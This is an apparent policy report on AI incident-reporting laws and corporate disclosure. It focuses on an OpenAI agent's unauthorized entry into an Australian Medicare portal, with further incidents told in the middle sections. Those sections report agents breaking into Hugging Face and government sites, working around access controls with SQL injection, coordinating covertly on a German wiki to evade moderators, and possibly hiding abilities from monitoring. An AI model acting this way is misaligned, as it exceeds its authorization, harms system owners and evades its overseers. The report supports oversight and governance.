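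California sued OpenAI on November 15, 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A claim that a company misled the public could also rest on ordinary consumer protection law, but the case could show what evidence a court requires to find that a developer knew of a danger.

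### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its publishing duties. It also has the same gap in covering a model that helps a novice attack a hospital.

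The biggest change is that a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts this with California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder to delay a report by putting off a formal finding. For example, a company that reasonably believes its model has deceived its staff cannot wait weeks for an internal review to finish before reporting it.

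Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. As in California, large developers must also send summaries of risk from internal use, but here they need the office's agreement to use any schedule other than every three months. The office can write further rules, such as what a company must report after an incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended act has no whistleblower section of its own.

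The New York office has more freedom than California to pass information on. It may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities," and the factors it can weigh include the need to coordinate with other agencies. The legislature did not define "governmental entities" or limit the term to American ones, so the office could argue that a foreign safety institute qualifies. A court might disagree, because the same passage exempts any report the office shares from New York's public records law, which suggests that the drafters had New York agencies in mind. Sharing would still be at the office's discretion, and a foreign government would have no right to ask for a report.

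### Federal law and the state laws

No federal statute appears to have overridden either state law, though members of Congress have proposed doing so. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate proposal that would also override state laws. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe releases. The negotiators had not yet published any text. If a federal duty to prevent harm replaced the state laws without a duty to disclose it, outsiders could end up knowing less.

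In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard," as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though it can direct government lawyers to challenge one in court.

Later federal measures have relied on cooperation. In August, the administration finalized the voluntary framework that the June order created, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials had not released the text by September. Other governments therefore could not tell what companies had agreed to share. On September 29, the White House announced another order and an industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and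 industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Federal contracts could also limit what developers report to California. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a federal testing agreement counted as such a contract and had a strict confidentiality clause, a company might argue that it could not include the test results in its reports to the state.

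### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers whose models exceed a computing threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative to handle this. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. The duty mostly concerns how a company manages risk, so it is closer to the OECD's questionnaire than to the European deadlines. The Act does not appear to create a specific channel for sharing companies' results with other governments.

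China's 2023 measures require companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. If they find illegal content, they must correct the problem and report it. Separate rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a significant cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than the American and European ones, but the rules were not written for frontier AI, so a worrying result in an internal test would not necessarily count as an incident.

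China also has a rule that could limit disclosure to a forum. Since 2021, people and organizations that find or publish security flaws in network products may not give undisclosed details to foreign organizations, except the product's maker. It is unclear whether a weakness in an AI model counts as such a flaw, but a Chinese developer might still hesitate to describe one at an international meeting without official approval.

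### How the three most detailed laws compare

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Known risks before any harm | Model report to the AI Office | Public summary at release; confidential summaries on internal use | Same as California |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
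| What the company must know | That its model was involved, or reasonably likely to have been | That an incident has happened | Enough for a reasonable belief that one has happened |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Passing reports to foreign governments | Yes, to regulators under a confidentiality arrangement | Not among the permitted recipients | Unclear |
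| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

### What could still reach an international forum

The American laws may require a report to a foreign authority in one narrow case. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and New York require the developer to inform an appropriate authority, and neither law limits this to US authorities. If a model built in San Francisco were about to cause deaths in Nairobi, the appropriate authority might well be the Kenyan police. But they would receive only an emergency warning about one incident, which is much less than a regular account of known risks.

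The confidentiality rules in all three laws mainly bind the authorities that receive the reports, and do not generally stop a company from sharing its own information. OpenAI or Anthropic could bring a version of its European model report to the UN Dialogue in New York next May, after removing trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. Contracts, export controls and national security law might require it to remove more. Even so, a company that has already written the report for the EU would find it hard to argue that preparing a version for other governments is too much work.

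## What happened when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal?

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the agency in September. The portal held only aggregate statistics, and there is no sign that anyone was harmed. But the case is unusually well documented, and a foreign government was unaware of a breach of its own system for about four weeks after OpenAI discovered it.

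### The access in June

OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body, and then turned to the Medicare portal. It got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia (June 18 in California). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

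OpenAI's models reached three other Australian systems that month, according to the company's own account, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). A public mapping tool at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau returned configuration files and logs. At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and retrieved aggregate survey results. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, they retrieved apparently public statistics but failed to get around access controls. OpenAI later gave notice of a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

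### How OpenAI found out, and how it told Australia

OpenAI did not notice any of this at the time. In July, one of its agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that the intrusion lasted days, and that OpenAI noticed only after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. OpenAI then reviewed the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. By August 12, 55 days after the Medicare access, its security team had documented it.

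OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. Its email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, in an inbox where members of the public can report security weaknesses. By the dates that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later gave, 84 days had passed since the access. (Counted in a single time zone, it was 83.)

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has since said it wanted to finish investigating before sending agencies a full account. OpenAI accepts that it should have shared its early findings. But its September 10 email was only five paragraphs long, and at least one detail in it changed. OpenAI wrote then that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Its later account included credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company may have learned more in the meantime, or it may have meant different kinds of credentials. Either way, Services Australia would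 have lost little by getting a partial report in August and corrections afterward.

The email's wording may also have caused delay. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified, and offered to brief the agency's security staff. A busy official could easily take that for an ordinary tip about a bug. Other governments would have wanted to know that a model had broken in on its own initiative while looking up statistics.

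### Two weeks inside the Australian government

On November 23, a government minister, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Together with press reports that Bot Mutiny collected, they give this sequence:

- September 11: Services Australia's cybersecurity staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
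- September 14: After the weekend, they began testing whether the vulnerability was real, and the agency's security chief gave other technology executives an early warning.
- September 15: They confirmed the vulnerability, and the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency.
- About September 19: The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach, nine days after the email.
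- September 22: Services Australia contacted OpenAI for details for the first time, and officials held a technical briefing with the company.

Gallagher said that before the briefing, the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing. The messages also show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said Altman did not mention the incident. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then, or whether the meeting came before the email. A duty to answer questions truthfully would not have been enough, because Marles could not have asked about a breach he had never heard of.

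Albanese made the breach public on September 24, Australian time, just after speaking to Altman by phone. He was in New York for the UN General Assembly. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government and that the way it did so was unacceptable. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also described the breach in a speech to the UN. Altman and the heads of other AI companies were also in New York, giving speeches that urged the UN to regulate AI, and no rule required Altman to mention the breach in his.

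OpenAI apologized for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28. It also promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized again to a parliamentary committee on October 6. At the same hearing, Anthropic said that it had reviewed its own records and found no unauthorized interactions with Australian government systems. This was useful to Australia, but other governments have no comparable answer about their own systems unless Anthropic has given them one.

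### What is agreed and what is disputed

OpenAI and the Australian government agree that an OpenAI agent reached the portal in June without authorization and that the company first gave notice on September 10. They also agree that the portal held aggregate data on topics such as health spending and drug subsidies. Neither knows of any patient records that the agent reached, but nobody independent has confirmed that it reached none. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive."

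The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, but some security experts doubt that it was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes archived versions of the site whose code directed queries to an address that required no login. The agent may therefore have followed the site's own instructions. Albanese, however, said the agent had found a way around repeated refusals.

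Both accounts may be partly right. An open address could explain how the agent got the statistics, but it does not obviously explain how the agent ran commands on the server or retrieved credentials. OpenAI described those actions three days after Martin's article appeared.

Albanese and OpenAI also disagree about what the agent wrote to the server. Albanese said it wrote data to a database, while OpenAI says it wrote files. The Record, the news site that published Martin's article, suggested that the files might have been chart images, which the portal had for years created automatically whenever someone requested a chart. OpenAI's email makes that less likely, because it describes "a small test file" that the model created and then read back, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to make its own model look worse. But neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs when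 these reports appeared, so outsiders could not settle the question.

The dispute affects what a company would have to report. OpenAI told the Institute of Health and Welfare about its case only on September 24, and says the activity fell below its disclosure threshold because the access seemed consistent with public access. It has not explained its thresholds. If a company must report only unauthorized access, it can wait while it debates whether a badly configured website was closed to the public. It could decide much sooner if it had to report anything its model did without staff approval, and the failed attempts to bypass access controls in the institute's case would have counted.

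### OpenAI's other published incidents

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month. The Medicare access was one of a cluster of incidents from the same few weeks. In mid-September, the company had announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing what it calls misalignment, including cases in which models act without authorization, coordinate with one another or evade oversight.

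Other researchers have found activity that OpenAI had not announced. Fortune (2026) reported on September 7 that OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as evidence that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If that is right, OpenAI knew about the incident and did not disclose it.

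Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also linked OpenAI to groups of agents that had probed the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June. The agents used standard hacking techniques, such as SQL injection, which enters database commands into a website's input fields. OpenAI said much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing.

The figure of 19 counts only the incidents OpenAI had chosen to publish, so the true number could be higher. Readers also cannot conclude from it that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than its competitors' agents, because a developer that has published fewer cases may have safer agents or may not have searched billions of old records.

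### Australia's review and planned law

The government ordered a rapid review on the day Albanese announced the breach. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) called for recommendations on what AI companies should have to report, at what threshold and through which channel. On November 10, the day after the Paris Call, Albanese released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports. The government withheld the findings at first, but PM&C has since published them in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

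The reviewers found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, though they called its cooperation since then constructive. They also criticized the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognize an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether it was anything new, so they did not consider the wider implications early on. The reviewers expect more such incidents, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had since revealed comparable ones outside Australia.

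The most relevant recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting," which would cover misaligned behavior as well as cyber incidents. Accepting it commits the government only to considering the idea. Albanese has gone further in public, promising a bill in 2027 and a new AI safety regulator that can enforce significant penalties. The government is considering six obligations for AI companies, including notifying Australia of incidents rapidly and having their models independently evaluated.

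Two other recommendations could work against each other. One is to explore protections for developers that report incidents and near misses, modeled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government may use information a company shares about a cyber incident. Such protections would give companies less reason to avoid looking for problems. The other is to explore new criminal penalties, including for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. A company that feared prosecution would be slower to submit evidence about its own model, unless the protections clearly covered it. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach.

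The reviewers also want closer contact with developers, including staff exchanges, and recommend encouraging companies to set up research and safety work in Australia so that the government has more leverage over them. Australia is a large enough market to try this, unlike many of the countries at the UN Dialogue.

It is not yet clear how quickly companies would have to report. Policy experts in The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) thought the new rules might mirror Australian laws that give companies 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. If the 72 hours had started on August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 15, which was 26 days before it did. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have broken the planned law.

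### Would existing rules have required notice to Australia?

None of the four main sets of rules and promises would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The deadlines in the table assume that OpenAI learned of the access on August 12, the date by which its security team had written the incident down. It may have known slightly earlier.

| | In force in August 2026? | Report due on these facts? | Deadline if a report had been due | Recipient | Notice to Australia due? |
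|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | No, signed in November | No firm promise on incidents | None | Not specified for known risks | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes | Doubtful | August 17 | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities in the EU | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably not | August 27 | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | Probably not | August 15 | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No |

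An agent breaking into a government server against its developer's wishes fits the Paris Call's description of an "AI control incident," but the signatories only recognized the value of sharing information about such incidents. Their promise to disclose known risks is firmer, and by August 12 OpenAI had evidence that one of its models would get around restrictions when it was stuck on a task. However, the company could have argued that a general sentence in a model card was enough. Australia is not among the countries listed as signatories.

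The closest European rule is the five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI could have replied that the AI Act covers models on the EU market and that this model was internal. That argument is strong unless the agent ran on a version of a model OpenAI was already selling there. OpenAI could also have argued that a breach exposing aggregate statistics was not serious. Even if it had reported the breach, the AI Office would not have had to tell Australia.

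California's law covers OpenAI, but the breach does not seem to fit any of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. The breach caused no known catastrophe, death or injury. The agent got around restrictions on a government website, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The activity logs could change that conclusion, but any report would still go to the California government rather than the Australian government.

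If the same thing happened in 2027, New York's law would probably not apply either, because it shares California's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. If it did apply, OpenAI would have to report the incident within 72 hours, and the New York office might then be allowed to tell Australia.

A strict deadline for telling the affected government would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 55 of the 84 days, and only closer monitoring of its agents could have shortened that period. After the email arrived, it took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, partly because no channel existed for reports of this kind.

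OpenAI eventually sent the email, although none of these four texts required it to. This is some evidence that developers will disclose incidents voluntarily, but it is a single case in which the data was not very sensitive and the company could tell the agency about a vulnerability to fix. A developer whose agent had taken patient records would have had much more to lose by reporting the incident.

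## How well have companies kept their promises to disclose?

Companies have only partly kept their promises to disclose. They publish a lot about what their models can do, which also helps sell the models, but much less about their safeguards and what they tell governments. Several research groups have scored companies on their disclosures, but a score can reflect only what a company made public, so a company that found a danger and left it out looks the same as one that never found any. The best evidence on omissions comes from outside evaluators who have read both a company's internal documents and the published versions.

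### The commitments to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, and Apple joined them in 2024. Although the companies made these promises to one government rather than an international forum, their commitment to tell governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards is very similar to one in the Hiroshima code. How they treated it is a reasonable guide to how they treat promises of this kind.

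Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company got a point for each indicator if the documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

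The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities. OpenAI did not get the point for reporting its models' limitations, but it has since promised, in the Paris Call, to disclose them.

Four of the indicators covered information sharing, with very different results:

| Indicator | Companies that got the point, out of 16 |
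|---|---|
| Joining a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Belonging to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |

All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the consortium. A company could earn the point by joining without sharing any such information, and the Hiroshima code has the same loophole.

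OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two companies to get the point for sharing with the government. Both had signed agreements letting the institute test their models, but the point does not show that either company volunteered a danger it had found. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed their own agreements in May 2026, so at least four companies would probably get the point if the study were repeated.

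A missing point does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company might have briefed officials privately and still scored zero. This is especially likely for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and some secrecy is sensible. Other scores were generous. For example, companies that make no audio or images automatically got points for watermarking.

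It is also unclear how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise to explain what they did to keep it.

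Governments are partly responsible for poor sharing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, rates 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for risks from advanced AI. It does not rate companies, although Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and other developers contributed to it. Using public information up to August 31, 2026, it found that fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the other countries, a company with a danger to report may have nowhere obvious to send it, as OpenAI's email to a Services Australia inbox showed. But the lack of a channel doesn't explain why companies leave things out of documents they publish themselves.

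### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve developers had done so by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

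Companies scored from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between the median and this combined score was largest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the median was 20% and a company copying its peers could reach 75%.

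Three of the findings affect disclosure directly:

- Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. If the developer of the hospital model had promised only to "consider" delaying its release, nobody could show that it broke the promise by releasing it.
- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that calls a risk "acceptable" without a measurable limit has told other governments very little.
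- Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for dangers outside the usual categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company that does not look for other dangers will have fewer known risks to disclose.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without a clear justification. Someone who reads only the current version wouldn't know that the company had once promised more.

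These scores measure what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may act differently. A developer could ignore an excellent framework or be more careful than a vague one requires. The study is therefore better evidence of how much the Seoul promise achieved than of whether companies followed their own policies.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave thirteen companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

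Some of the decline comes from changes in method. The researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. For six companies, including Anthropic, they also had to gather the information themselves instead of using company-prepared reports. These changes make it hard to tell how much more secretive any one company became, even Meta, whose score fell 29 points, or OpenAI, whose score fell 14.

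Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and the effects of their models after release. They were more open about tests for capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. A delegate could learn that a model passed a test without being able to judge whether the test was hard.

For the 2024 edition of the index, the researchers asked companies to fill in reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. They must already have had much of this information but did not publish it until someone asked. A duty to disclose would remove the need to ask, though the result suggests that a forum could learn a lot just by sending companies a detailed questionnaire.

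In another case, the developer AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in the 2024 edition, but not in 2025. A developer knows how much computing power it used, so readers can be confident that AI21 Labs left out information it had. Omissions about dangers are harder to detect, because a developer that publishes no failed safety tests may have hidden the failures, or its model may have passed every test.

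The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, is broader. Stelling and colleagues say it has 33 indicators in six domains, so a company's overall rating depends on many practices besides disclosure.

### What METR found in Anthropic's internal documents

The most detailed evidence about what a developer leaves out concerns Anthropic, which has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read unpublished material. Anthropic reports on the risks from its models every three to six months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) summarizes the August 2026 report. In it, Anthropic rated the risk that a model would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions as "low," up from "very low," after its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The company also revealed that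 its staff were heavily using Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

This is more than Anthropic had promised in the Hiroshima code, which calls for a report when a company releases a significant new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes the limits of its own analysis, including the possibility that its models are better at hiding their abilities than the company believes. Few of the international promises call for a company to disclose reasons to doubt its own risk assessment.

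METR read the internal version. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

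The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These made the reviewers think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been overconfident in an important safeguard.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But it could have left them out and still told readers that the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but to its credit, it let METR publish these criticisms without redactions.

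### The redacted evidence on AI research

In a second METR project, the evaluators had more access, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster improvement leaves a company less time to test each model and outsiders less time to respond. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

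In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. But it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

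Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged in a public reply that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up.

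This argument has some merit, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make a dangerous race worse. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason justified each one. Under the Seoul commitments, a company needs a stronger justification for withholding commercial secrets than for withholding information that would increase risk. A company can therefore justify a redaction that serves both purposes by citing risk alone.

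METR's access also showed that a public statement can be accurate but leave out something important. Anthropic's public August report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Anthropic treats a doubling as the point at which AI that speeds up its own development may start to become a problem. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

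The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, and the company told the public that it was less confident in this judgment. But a government official could easily have concluded that the threshold was still some distance away. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

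### Cases where omissions mattered less

Other METR reviews found fewer problems with what companies had left out. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and considered the evidence generally clear. In a pilot project from February to March 2026, METR studied the danger of AI agents operating without authorization inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

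A company can also mislead readers through poor analysis. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A rule that only required companies to publish their evidence would not have corrected the mistake, because somebody also had to check that evidence.

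### What employees told Axios

Some evidence about unreleased models comes from employees. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on November 24. She reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

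OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Both replies are about what the companies might do with the models. Other governments would also want to know which tests the models failed and how badly.

The story is weaker evidence than METR's reviews because its sources were anonymous, it says "many employees" without giving a number, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The story is also consistent with responsible behavior, since a company that finds a model unsafe should keep it from the public. But if the account of the tests is right, both companies had known risks to disclose. They had signed the Paris Call two weeks earlier, though they could argue that its promise on known risks doesn't cover unreleased models.

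The public had some information, since Anthropic had described Model 2 in August. California may have learned more from the confidential summaries that large developers must send it. A foreign government would not necessarily learn from either source about the tests that worried the employees.

### How to measure what companies leave out

Suppose one developer runs ten safety tests, finds no danger and publishes all ten results. Another runs twenty, ten of which reveal serious problems, and publishes only the ten good results. Researchers who score public documents would give both developers the same mark, or might score the second higher if its reports were longer. More indicators would not help, because the missing results are not in the public documents.

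METR's review design comes closest to measuring omissions directly. An evaluator reads the company's internal record and states publicly whether the company withheld anything important. What the evaluator can detect depends heavily on the terms of access. For the October review, METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it could identify what the company had removed from the published version but not what the company had never written down. In the November project, METR could also question staff and examine data, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

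Anthropic has offered METR wider access than the October reviewers had. It announced on October 15 that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six staff of outside evaluator METR employee-level internal access"). Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but a right to publish conclusions is much less useful if the company can still remove the supporting evidence, as it did in November.

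This design also depends on the company's consent. Anthropic's omissions are the best documented because it let outsiders look for them, so it would be unfair to conclude that it hides more than its competitors. A developer that refused would avoid this kind of criticism, which gives companies a reason to refuse unless all of them have to accept a review.

Outside review can also uncover things the company did not know. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some records, and that staff noticed this in August while collecting material for METR. Those records revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then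 searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The July disclosure was incomplete, but there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding the fourth incident. Without the work for METR, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find it.

Outside researchers can compare the incidents a company has published with those they find independently, as they did when they traced agents on a German wiki to OpenAI. If they found ten incidents involving one developer, and it had already published six, they could estimate that it discloses roughly 60% of incidents of that kind, though it might not have noticed some of the other four. This method would work best for agents that reach other people's websites, because they leave traces there. It could not detect a failed test that stayed inside the company, such as one showing that a model can guide a novice into a hospital's network.

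## How does reporting a risk or a gap differ from lobbying?

Lobbying means trying to influence what officials decide, while reporting a risk means giving them evidence, including evidence that could lead to a decision the company would dislike. A company can do both in one conversation. The two are hardest to separate when it reports a governance gap, because pointing out that no rule exists usually amounts to asking for one.

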